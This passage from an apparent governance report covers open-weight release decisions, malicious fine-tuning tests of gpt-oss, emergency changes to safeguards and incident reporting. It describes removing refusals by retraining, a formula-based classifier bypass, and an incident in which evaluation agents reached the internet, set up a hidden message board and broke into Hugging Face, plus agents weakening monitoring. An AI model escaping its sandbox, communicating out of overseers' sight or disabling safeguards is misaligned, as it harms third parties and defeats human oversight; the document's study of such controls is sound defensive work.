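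By early December, the lab had found 80 summaries and thought that 46 models still lacked one. Its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The best grades went mostly to small open projects, such as the Swiss model Apertus. The lab's scoring method treats optional details as required, so a low grade doesn't prove that a company broke the law.

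California has a similar law, with similar results. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic described their data only in general terms, in line with the "high-level summary" the law calls for.

Even a perfect summary of training data would reveal little about how the data was approved. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that such laws leave the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset hidden. The EU template covers the model, the data sources and how the provider processed them, but it doesn't require the provider to explain who approved a source or whether anyone objected. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives four examples of changes that need review, and none is a change of training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers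 had mentioned filtering harmful content from their data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked. Regulators could ask for the job title of the person who approved each major source and the date of the decision, since neither is likely to be a trade secret.

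## Approving the release of model weights

When a developer hosts a model, the weights stay on its own computers and every request passes through its safeguards. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and the developer loses most of its ways to limit harm. It can't recall the model, because deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. It can't see how people use the copies, so it won't notice someone trying many phrasings of the same dangerous request. If it finds a fault, it can offer a corrected version, but an attacker will keep the old one.

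Users can also remove the safeguards. Classifiers and monitors are separate programs that a user can leave out, and a user can train the model further so that it stops refusing requests. Amazon published a large model called Ergo on December 1, 2026, with a licence that bans deliberately bypassing its safeguards. The next day, *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that versions with the safeguards bypassed were circulating on Hugging Face.

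Approvers have to assess what the model could do after other people modify it. A high refusal rate shows how the model will respond to honest users and attackers who make little effort, but it is weak evidence of how the model will respond after someone spends a few days retraining it.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

The best-documented weight release is gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI published on August 5, 2025. They were its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger model runs on a single data-centre GPU, and the smaller can run on a machine with 16 GB of memory.

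OpenAI postponed the release of its open-weight model twice. Sam Altman attributed the first delay, from June, to "something unexpected and quite amazing" rather than to safety concerns, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025). On July 11, with the launch planned for the following week, he delayed it again for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, as Gizmodo (2025) reported. OpenAI's Aidan Clark also said the model "can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

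The main test was malicious fine-tuning, in which OpenAI researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They first trained the larger model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero with little loss of ability. They then used OpenAI's most effective methods to train one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because the model was far from the High threshold and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

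In biology, the researchers compared the model with human experts on four tests.

| Test | Expert mark | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | Below |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Below |

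Overall, the fine-tuned model was slightly weaker than o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models, which the company had judged below High. SecureBio ran four more biology tests and found that the two models performed about equally well.

The hacking version improved so little that the difference could have been chance. It still performed worse than o3, and no model completed any of five simulated network break-ins unaided. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional-level competition challenges. That many failures would probably expose an attacker on a live network, but an attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could tolerate them.

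Most of the hacking failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon, so the result is less durable than it looks. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple supporting software and acknowledged that more elaborate software had helped models in other studies. The weights will still be available when somebody writes better software for them, so a test in 2025 can't establish the worst that people could do with the model in 2028.

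The researchers also checked whether filtering the training data had helped. OpenAI had roughly halved several of its biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. Once both models had stopped refusing, they did about equally well in biology. O'Brien and colleagues got a much better result by removing dangerous biology almost entirely, so halving the datasets probably didn't remove enough.

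### What the reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. They read an early draft of the paper and details of the training data, and had a one-hour question-and-answer session with the researchers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent. OpenAI added training data on finding faults in protocols, and built the test of unpublished protocols because published ones might already have been in the models' training data.

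OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations:

- One was to let the model make several attempts in every test and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little from doing it everywhere.
- Another was to stop using the test of published protocols to set its thresholds, because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it measured something the other tests missed.
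- The third was to estimate what an attacker could do by combining gpt-oss with a closed model, using the open one for whatever the closed one refused. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its harmless stand-in questions, so the exercise would reveal little about truly malicious tasks.

The third reply describes a limit of the stand-in questions but doesn't address the reviewers' concern. An attacker can use both a hosted model and an open one, and the open one may matter most for the few steps that every hosted model blocks.

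In its own account, METR (2025) counted eight of its 17 recommendations as implemented, while OpenAI counted nine. The bigger disagreement was about thresholds. METR wanted clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but didn't disclose them or explain how it had set them, so outsiders could see the scores but couldn't compare them with the thresholds.

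The test of published protocols mattered a lot because, as METR noted, it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. But GPT-6 Astra also scored well below 54% on OpenAI's test of this kind, and OpenAI still treated the model as High in biology. A low score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to publish. The test of unpublished protocols is better support for OpenAI's decision, because Astra passed it and gpt-oss did not.

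METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI had limited the review to improvements in testing that it could make within 14 business days. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft.

### The comparison with other open models

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss didn't reach the High capability level in biology or hacking. The company also asked whether gpt-oss would give attackers much that they couldn't already download. It gave this question more weight than in earlier releases because it couldn't meaningfully intervene afterwards.

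At first, OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss about three to five points better. Two more Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2, came out partway through the process. OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology and concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do.

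OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, so the comparison probably underestimated the others and was cautious in that respect. But gpt-oss looked safer in August than it would have in June, partly because competitors had published stronger models. If each developer measures its release against the latest open model, every release can pass while the models available to attackers keep getting more capable. Wallace and colleagues also warned of this and recommended considering absolute risk as well.

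### What publication offers

Releasing weights can also bring benefits that a hosted service can't. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patients' records to another company, and OpenAI suggested that open models could be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost matter most. Cornelißen found that the version of Ergo hosted on Amazon's cloud might process European customers' requests anywhere in the world, so a company that wants processing only in Europe has to run the model on servers it controls.

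Because the release of model weights cannot be reversed, it also protects users from losing access to a model. A government order cut off Anthropic's customers from two models for 19 days in June 2026, but nobody could have taken away a model they had already downloaded. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the French company pitched Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. People who had grown attached to GPT-4o could have kept it indefinitely if OpenAI had released its weights.

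Releasing weights also helps researchers, as the follow-up work on subliminal learning showed. OpenAI did not train gpt-oss's written reasoning to look good, partly so that outsiders could study whether such reasoning reveals misbehaviour.

Publishing model weights may benefit defenders the most and also put them at the most risk. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only a small fraction of the organisations it thought would need such tools. Published weights would be available to all of those organisations, and to the attackers they defend against, on the same day.

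### A rule for weighing benefit and risk

Suppose serious misuse of a model has probability p and would cause a loss L. A developer that only hosts the model can withdraw it after a fraction f of the loss has occurred. The expected loss is therefore pfL for hosting and pL for publishing the weights. Publishing is worthwhile only if its extra benefit over hosting exceeds pL(1 − f).

The invented company estimates that p is 2%, L is $500 million and f is 0.1. The expected loss is $1 million from hosting and $10 million from publishing, so publishing has to bring at least $9 million more benefit than hosting.

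The rule assumes that misuse is equally likely whether the model is hosted or published. This is rarely true, because publication removes the monitoring and bans that deter some attackers. If the 2% probability applies to the hosted model and publication raises it to 6%, the expected loss from publishing is $30 million and the extra benefit must reach $29 million. The company must estimate the probability of misuse for the modified model, so it needs a test like OpenAI's.

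Nobody knows p accurately, and that uncertainty is a reason to test before publishing. Suppose there is a 90% chance that p is 0.5% and a 10% chance that it is 15.5%, so the average is still 2%. If publishing would bring $12 million in extra benefit, the company expects to gain $3 million by publishing now. If a month of tests could show which figure is right, the company would publish in the safer case, for a gain of $9.75 million, and keep the model hosted in the other. Its expected gain would rise to about $8.8 million, so the tests are worth up to $5.8 million. If the company could undo the publication, it could instead publish and watch what happened.

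The benefits of a release are hard to count because they are spread widely. If 30,000 small firms each gained $300, the gains would total the required $9 million, though the developer might earn none of it. Most of the losses would also fall on people outside the company. A company that considers only its own gains and losses could therefore withhold a useful model or release a dangerous one.

If competitors' models already provide the same ability, only the increase in the probability of misuse counts. If publishing one more model raises that probability by 0.2 percentage points, the company needs only $900,000 in extra benefit to justify the release. But ten developers who reason this way could together add the full two points. A developer that discounts the harm because of its competitors must also discount the benefit, since a hospital that already has a good open model gains little from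 another.

The rule also fails if the harm comes all at once. If a hosted model could help someone release a pathogen before the developer noticed, f is close to 1 and the rule requires almost no extra benefit to justify publication. This is only because withdrawing the hosted model would come too late to help. Publication is still not safe, and the developer may have to refuse both kinds of release. Estimates of p for losses of that size can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the rule is more useful for exposing a bad argument than for producing a number.

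### Releasing weights in stages

Developers can't stage a release of weights in the usual way, by starting with 5% of the public, because the weights would soon spread to everyone. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, it staged the release by model size instead. The company feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news and spam and to impersonate others on a large scale, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions, about a twelfth the size of the largest. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own copy of the full model.

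Staged release gave OpenAI nine months to watch how people used smaller versions of GPT-2 before it published the most capable one, although in hindsight the fear of misuse looks exaggerated for such a weak model. The method works only if people's use of a small version can show how they will use the large one. A developer also can't reverse any stage of the release.

Mistral opened a hosted preview of Large 4 on October 6, 2026, promised that day to publish the weights by the end of the month, and published them on October 29, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. During a preview, a developer can watch for misuse and still withdraw the model. However, Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks between the preview and the release, and its score on one test of command-line work rose by 13 points to 41%, so the published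 model was more capable than the one people had tried. Mistral had also promised the weights before the preview could produce any evidence, which made it harder to treat the preview as a gate.

### What other developers publish about their tests

Wallace and colleagues observed that developers of recent open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests. A year later, Mistral presented Large 4's safety in much the same way, reporting that the model refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests on average, more than any other open model Mistral tested. Moonshot's Kimi K3 refused 94% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 51%. These figures help a company choose a model for its staff, but refusal is the safeguard that a determined attacker would remove first.

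Mistral also published evidence of what the model might still be able to do after that. Large 4 scored 51% on an independent index of finding, reproducing and patching security flaws. Mistral presented this as a defensive strength, but attackers also need to find and reproduce flaws. An approver could combine the two results by asking what the model scores once it no longer refuses anything.

Amazon's safety framework commits the company not to deploy a model that exceeds its risk thresholds "without appropriate safeguards in place". In January 2026, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues at Amazon published an evaluation of another model, Nova 2.0 Lite, under that framework. It covered weapons of mass destruction, hacking and automated AI research. For an open model like Ergo, the strength of this commitment depends on which safeguards Amazon considers appropriate, since people can remove refusals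 and filters within a day.

Ergo is also much more capable than gpt-oss was. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo completed 65.4% of the company's private software tasks, compared with 55.3% for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released as a closed model in April. These tasks test ordinary programming, not hacking, but an open model that outperforms a leading closed model from the same year needs its own worst-case test. The US government's review covers only closed American models, so Amazon's own approvers were probably the only people who could have stopped the release.

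The 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework states more clearly when the company would refuse to release a model. Meta said it would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophe, and would stop developing one that would "uniquely enable" one. Judging whether a model "uniquely" enables a catastrophe means comparing it with existing tools, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, and carries the same risk that the standard will fall as other developers publish more.

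Moonshot's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 described automated attempts to jailbreak the released model. The results are useful evidence about the model's safeguards, but not about a version without them. Chinese developers' choices also affect other developers' release gates, because Kimi K2 was one of the models that made gpt-oss seem like a small addition to the open models already available. In 2026, Amazon and Mistral both used newer Kimi models as benchmarks.

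OpenAI's test of gpt-oss therefore remains the best example for other developers to follow, though it is expensive. A smaller company may not have the staff or computing power to imitate an attacker with a budget in the millions. It could pay an outside laboratory to run the test or share a test with other developers, and neither option would require it to publish its methods.

### The last checks before publication

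Suppose the invented company decides to publish a small version of its coding assistant. The approvers have accepted the worst-case results, and five checks remain.

| Check | What the company confirms |
|---|---|
| Licence | It has the right to publish everything in the package, and its terms state what users may do. |
| Files and hashes | Every file's hash matches the version that passed the tests, and the folder contains nothing else. |
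| Documentation | The model card gives the test results, known weaknesses, and safeguards that users must add themselves. |
| Safety tools | A classifier and working instructions are ready on the same day. |
| Authority to publish | Two named people have to act together, and neither can do it alone. |

A licence mostly restrains companies with something to lose, such as banks, and does little to deter someone building an attack tool. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use. Amazon's terms for Ergo are stricter. Companies that offer Ergo to others as a hosted model need a separate contract once their total revenue reaches $20 million a year, and Amazon requires human oversight for consequential decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law.

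The file check prevents a developer from accidentally releasing a dangerous version of its model. OpenAI's worst-case tests produced versions of gpt-oss that almost never refused and had extra training in biology or hacking, and the company kept those weights private. But any developer that runs such tests will have dangerous versions with similar names on the same computers as the release version, and an engineer could upload the wrong folder. Comparing hashes before the files become public would catch the mistake.

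Documentation matters more for released weights than for a hosted model because other people will build the rest of the system. For this reason, OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a model card instead of a system card. OpenAI warned that gpt-oss was worse than o4-mini at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, and that developers shouldn't show users its raw reasoning without filtering it. A company that missed either warning could build an unsafe product even if the model had passed every test.

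OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model based on an internal tool for checking content against written safety rules. Honest developers can use it to replace some of the protection that a hosted service would provide. Releasing such a tool with the model is better than releasing it later, because many developers will build their product in the first few weeks and not redesign it.

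The final control is access to the account that makes the files public. The company should upload them privately, have someone who didn't prepare them compare the hashes, and require both that person and the preparer to approve making them public. Its directors also need notice, because they can't reverse the decision afterwards. If the company sends them the review file three days before publication, a director who sees a problem still has time to stop the release.

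## Emergency changes to safety-critical components

Safety-critical components are parts whose failure would weaken protection against serious harm, such as a classifier, a system prompt or an access rule. When one fails, the harm may spread faster than reviewers can work, so the developer needs to make an emergency change and complete the full review afterwards. A developer that hosts its own model can change these components within minutes, but nobody can quickly repair published weights.

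Emergency changes are risky because a few people, often tired and short of information, alter the parts that reviewers examined most closely at the release gate. A loose definition of "emergency" also lets teams rush ordinary work through the emergency process, as some of the British firms in the FCA's sample may have done.

### Nine steps on a Saturday

At 14:00 on a Saturday, an outside researcher emails the invented company. Requests written as spreadsheet formulas get past its classifier, and the coding assistant answers them with working attack tools. Someone posted the trick on a public forum that morning. Even with everyone called in, the complete tests and sign-offs for a new classifier would take 12 hours. The company follows a procedure that it wrote months earlier:

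1. Declare an emergency. The engineer on call does this at 14:10. Anyone on the rota may do so without a manager's permission if serious harm seems likely before a normal review could finish.
2. Name one person in charge. The rota already lists an incident lead, who can restrict the product without asking the product team.
3. Contain the harm. The lead suspends 11 accounts that have used the trick and turns off the feature that lets the model run code.
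4. Make the smallest reversible change. An engineer adds a rule that blocks requests containing long formulas. The rule has its own off switch, and the classifier stays as it was.
5. Have a second person check it. A colleague who didn't write the rule reads it and tries the off switch.
6. Run a short, fixed set of tests. In 20 minutes, the team tries 200 known attacks, 300 ordinary requests and 50 messages from people in distress.
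7. Log the change. The entry records what changed, who approved it, what they knew and which tests they skipped.
8. Set an expiry date. The approval for the rule lasts seven days.
9. Complete the full review by a deadline. By Wednesday evening, testers repeat every test that the change could affect, and the usual people sign off or reject it. If they miss the deadline, the incident lead has to tell the directors why.

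The rule goes live at 15:15. Retraining the classifier would be a better fix, but it could alter thousands of unrelated decisions, so the company leaves that for the review. Similarly, OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt before it began the full rollback.

Containment comes before the fix because it doesn't require anyone to understand the fault. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes an incident plan for developers of advanced models that treats emergency shutdown as one of a range of corrections. A company that has prepared only a shutdown may hesitate to use it, since it would cut off every customer to stop a few. Suspending accounts or removing one feature is easier to order at short notice.

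The second check matters most when the first person is confident and in a hurry. It has to involve a human, because AI agents have weakened safety monitoring after misreading routine instructions as permission to do so. The company should choose the tests in advance, because people under pressure tend to test whether the fix works and forget to test what else it might break.

When an added restriction reaches its expiry date, the system should page a named person, who has to renew or replace it. If the formula rule instead switched itself off after seven days, the company would reopen the vulnerability without anyone deciding to. A temporary exemption from a safeguard, however, should end automatically.

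### Tightening and loosening

The company could add the formula rule before the full review because the rule tightens a safeguard. If the rule is wrong, it blocks harmless requests, the people affected complain, and an engineer can switch it off. It is much harder to notice when a classifier has been loosened too far, because attackers who benefit will keep quiet, and the first sign of trouble may be an attack that nobody can undo. The company can therefore often tighten a safeguard before the review, but it should wait for the tests before loosening one.

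Tightening a rule can still block legitimate users. If one in 200 of the company's 200,000 daily conversations contains a long formula for an innocent reason, the rule blocks 1,000 legitimate conversations a day, mostly from accountants, and 7,000 before it expires. If attackers try the trick 50 times a day, the rule blocks 20 legitimate conversations for each attack. Some of the blocked users may be security engineers defending against the same attack tools. Broader restrictions affect more legitimate users. In June 2026, all of Anthropic's customers lost access to two models because of a government order.

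These complaints create pressure to loosen the rule early. By Monday, the head of sales will have a list of angry customers, but nobody will know which attacks the rule prevented. So without a firm requirement for a review, the company is likely to remove a good emergency safeguard.

Loosening a safeguard can occasionally be urgent for safety reasons. A new filter might stop a poisons centre from asking about an antidote, or block a hospital's engineers fighting off a cyberattack. The incident lead could then exempt those accounts for a few hours, with the safety lead's approval. Returning everyone to the previous version is acceptable only if that version passed a full review and the danger that prompted the new filter has gone.

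Some changes tighten one protection and loosen another. Turning off web access stops a model from attacking websites but also stops it from looking up a current helpline number. A new paragraph in the system prompt can make the model refuse one dangerous request but follow an older safety instruction less reliably. If the incident lead can't tell which effect is larger, the change should go through the stricter approval process for changes that loosen protections.

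### When to act before the review

The incident lead can compare the harm from waiting with the risk of a bad fix. Let h be the harm per hour while the fault remains, t the hours a full review would take, p the chance that a hurried fix is bad, and D the damage a bad fix would do. The company should make the hurried fix if h × t is greater than p × D.

In the example, the fault causes 2 units of harm per hour and the review takes 12 hours, so waiting would cause 2 × 12 = 24 units of harm. The hurried fix has a 10% chance of causing 100 units of harm, so its expected harm is 0.1 × 100 = 10 units. The company should therefore deploy the fix without waiting for the review. It should wait if the review could finish in under 5 hours, or if the chance of a bad fix were above 24%.

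The lead should contain the harm before calculating whether to wait for a full review of the fix, because containment can reverse the answer. If suspending the accounts and turning off the code feature cut the harm to 0.5 units per hour, waiting would cause only 6 units of harm. The company should then keep those restrictions and give the fix its full review.

The same arithmetic can set the length of the emergency tests. Suppose each hour of testing halves the chance of a bad fix.

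| Hours of testing | Harm while testing | Expected damage from a bad fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.25 | 7.25 |

Two hours is best here, although the first hour brings most of the benefit. If the harm were 20 units per hour, the company should release the fix at once.

The rule assumes that the fix ends the harm and that a full review would catch any bad fix. If the formula rule stopped only half of the attacks, acting now would save 12 units instead of 24, barely more than the expected damage. Nobody will know these numbers accurately during the incident, but rough guesses are enough when one side of the comparison is several times larger. Recording the guesses in the log lets reviewers check later whether the lead tends to underestimate D.

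The damage a protective update could cause is easy to underestimate. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent Windows computers an update meant to help them detect new methods of attack. The update didn't match the software that read it, and about 8.5 million computers crashed, disrupting airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed computers couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike released new versions of its software in stages but sent this type of update to everyone at once, because its purpose was a rapid response to threats. The company later promised to stage these updates too.

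A very short staged rollout is often possible even in an emergency. If the invented company first applied its fix to 1% of traffic for half an hour, the delay would cause about 1 unit of harm. An obvious fault, such as a crash, would show up while it could do only about 1% of the damage, so the expected damage would fall from 10 units to 0.1. A subtle fault could go unnoticed in such a brief trial, which is one reason for the full review afterwards.

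### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a fast-track clause for rare cases in which a risk of severe harm develops quickly, such as when the company's understanding of a model's safety changes. OpenAI can then ask the Safety Advisory Group to process a report urgently, and the group's chair should coordinate any immediate response with the company's leadership.

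The clause speeds up advice but is incomplete as an emergency procedure, because it sets no deadline for the group and doesn't require a fuller review afterwards. It also applies equally to adding and removing safeguards, so a company could use it when it urgently wanted to loosen a filter. The leadership can already act without the group, so the clause mainly affects whether expert advice arrives in time to be useful.

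In an appendix to the framework, OpenAI lists the time it takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak as a possible metric, but doesn't set a target. Publishing this number would be useful, because a long delay gives attackers time to use and share the jailbreak.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives more detail on process in its outline of an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Warnings can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether an event counts as a safety incident, judge its severity and notify the relevant teams. Response teams then contain the harm and investigate the cause, scope and impact. Afterwards, OpenAI makes longer-term repairs and checks whether it has to report the incident. The outline gives no deadlines in hours or days for the company's own steps, and it requires a retrospective only "if needed", which leaves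 room to skip it.

In December 2023, OpenAI promised regular safety drills to test the company against commercial pressure and its own culture. When it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it decided to "deprioritize safety drills". It said it was shifting its attention to continuous red-teaming and assessment of its safeguards, an approach it considered more durable.

Red-teaming is probably better than a drill for finding a weak classifier, but a drill tests other things, such as whether the engineer on call knows who can shut a system down and whether that person answers the phone. A company needs both, because an alert from an excellent classifier doesn't help if the person who receives it thinks another team is responsible.

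In October 2024, Anthropic described how it planned to respond quickly to jailbreaks, in a non-binding account of safeguards it was still building. It expected to learn of new jailbreaks from classifiers that examined past conversations, or from outsiders seeking its bug bounties. Engineers would start on a patch, and if they couldn't finish it immediately, they could adjust the model's prompt to reinforce its safety rules. Human reviewers would handle difficult cases. Anthropic also planned to retrain its classifiers against the new attack, test them and share information with partners. Changing the prompt first is sensible because a prompt is easy to edit and restore quickly, although the model may still ignore it.

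Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy also requires the company to either keep to the protections described in its Risk Report or track and report noteworthy deviations, including temporary ones. The next report must discuss how those deviations affected the overall level of risk. This should discourage staff from temporarily switching off a classifier without reporting it.

Temporary changes are the weak point. Anthropic promises a "strong attempt" to ensure that ongoing changes don't significantly increase risk, but it expressly distinguishes these from temporary changes, which the promise doesn't cover. The public might also learn about a deviation only months later, since Risk Reports come out every three to six months. An expiry date would help by fixing in advance how long a "temporary" change can last.

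### The response to the Hugging Face break-in

The largest published example of an emergency change at an AI company is OpenAI's response to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The response began with a failed fix. On July 4, heavy activity by OpenAI's agents brought down Artifactory, an internal service from which models could install software packages. The agents had been using it to exchange messages and reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the security team opened an incident the next day, blocked a known route to greater access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. Cybersecurity evaluations then resumed.

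By July 8, the agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. Within days they had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The security team had closed the holes it knew about, but the leaders of the response didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Another team had seen signs of both problems in May. The responders repaired the service without asking why the agents kept attacking it. Requiring them to explain the cause before restarting the service might have prevented the break-in.

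A security alert on July 19 finally led staff to discover the agents' activity. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs that day, connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20 and disclosed its involvement on July 21. Hugging Face, the victim, had announced the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the main model involved.

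In the second, much broader response, OpenAI suspended its most capable models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited and secure way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed changes first. A month after the alert, many workloads for the Astra model were still waiting to move to stricter environments, and workloads for safety and alignment research had priority.

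OpenAI applied the asymmetry between tightening and loosening controls on a large scale. It could suspend whole categories of work without proving that each run was dangerous, but it could restart a run only after establishing that the run was safe. This process was expensive, and the company separately slowed its training of new models. Restarting everything after one general repair would have cost less, but OpenAI had tried something close to that in early July.

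OpenAI then set a time limit for responding to alerts. Its expanded monitoring system starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

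Under the 30-minute limit, a team that is still unsure about an alert is expected to pause the model. Without such a rule, the team can keep investigating for a day while the model keeps running, and nobody has to take responsibility for letting it continue. The wording "expected to" means the pause isn't an absolute requirement, and a team under pressure might declare an alert false too readily. Someone should later check a sample of the dismissed alerts.

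The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made the work more urgent. Astra's hacking ability was the other main reason.

Teams also need a fast way to carry out a decision to pause. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, introduced in November, that connects all research workloads and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the company meets all three targets, about an hour passes between the first automated alert and the stop. OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, so an hour would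 have been fast enough. But engineers made that estimate after studying the incident closely, and a new kind of misbehaviour might take longer to notice.

Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself fails. This suits research, where an unnecessary stop mainly wastes time and money. The choice is harder for a customer product because a fault in the safety system could cut off every customer, including hospitals. The company should decide in advance which services stop and which switch to a simpler, more restricted model.

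OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in escalating early warnings had contributed to the break-in. It is now writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. A drill might have exposed the lack of such rules earlier, though it is impossible to know whether the drills that OpenAI deprioritised would have covered this case. For the most severe problems, OpenAI eventually wants systems that shut a model down without waiting for a person. This is reasonable because an automatic system that can only add restrictions does limited damage when it is wrong, but restarting the model should still require human approval.

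### Two failures with Grok

Being able to change a prompt in minutes is useful in an emergency, but it also lets one person or one faulty update change a product's behaviour for millions of people. This happened twice in 2025 to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which also answers posts on the social network X.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone edited the system prompt of the version of Grok that replies on X. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that the edit was unauthorised, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and circumvented the company's review of prompt changes. The company didn't name the person responsible.

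xAI promised three controls. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that outsiders could see each change. It would add checks to prevent employees from editing the prompt without review, and it would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The second promise addressed the cause most directly, because employees could bypass the review xAI had before May, which left it largely dependent on their compliance.

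The second failure began at about 11 p.m. on July 7, when xAI updated code that prepares instructions for Grok. According to the company, the update brought back outdated instructions, including to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to fear offending people who were "politically correct". Grok repeated extremist views from users' posts, made antisemitic remarks and praised Adolf Hitler. xAI noticed bad responses on the morning of July 8 but didn't switch the bot off until the afternoon, about 16 hours after the update.

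xAI apologised on July 12. It said it had removed the old code and reorganised the system to prevent further abuse, and it promised to publish the bot's new prompt.

The controls from May were poorly suited to this fault. A check on who edits the prompt won't catch code that adds old instructions to it automatically, and outsiders who read the published prompt can't see text the software inserts later. A better test would examine the complete text the model receives just before it answers. Publishing the prompt did let outsiders see that xAI had also deleted a line about "politically incorrect" claims from the main prompt on July 8.

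The slow shutdown was a separate failure. By the morning of July 8, the bot was posting hateful material, and the company could have switched off its replies while it investigated. Few people depend on a chatbot that answers posts on a social network, so a pause would have done little damage. Under the decision rule, the company should clearly have acted first.

### Deadlines for reporting an incident

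Lawyers need to join an emergency response early, because some legal deadlines expire before engineers understand what went wrong.

| Law or code | Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| California's SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days, to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
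| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

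The European deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved. The company then has to send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after resolving it.

Many emergency changes never lead to a report because legal definitions of reportable incidents focus on severe outcomes. In California, for example, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A jailbreak that the company blocks before anyone gets hurt would usually fall outside the law, even if it revealed a serious weakness. Regulators will see few near misses unless companies report them voluntarily.

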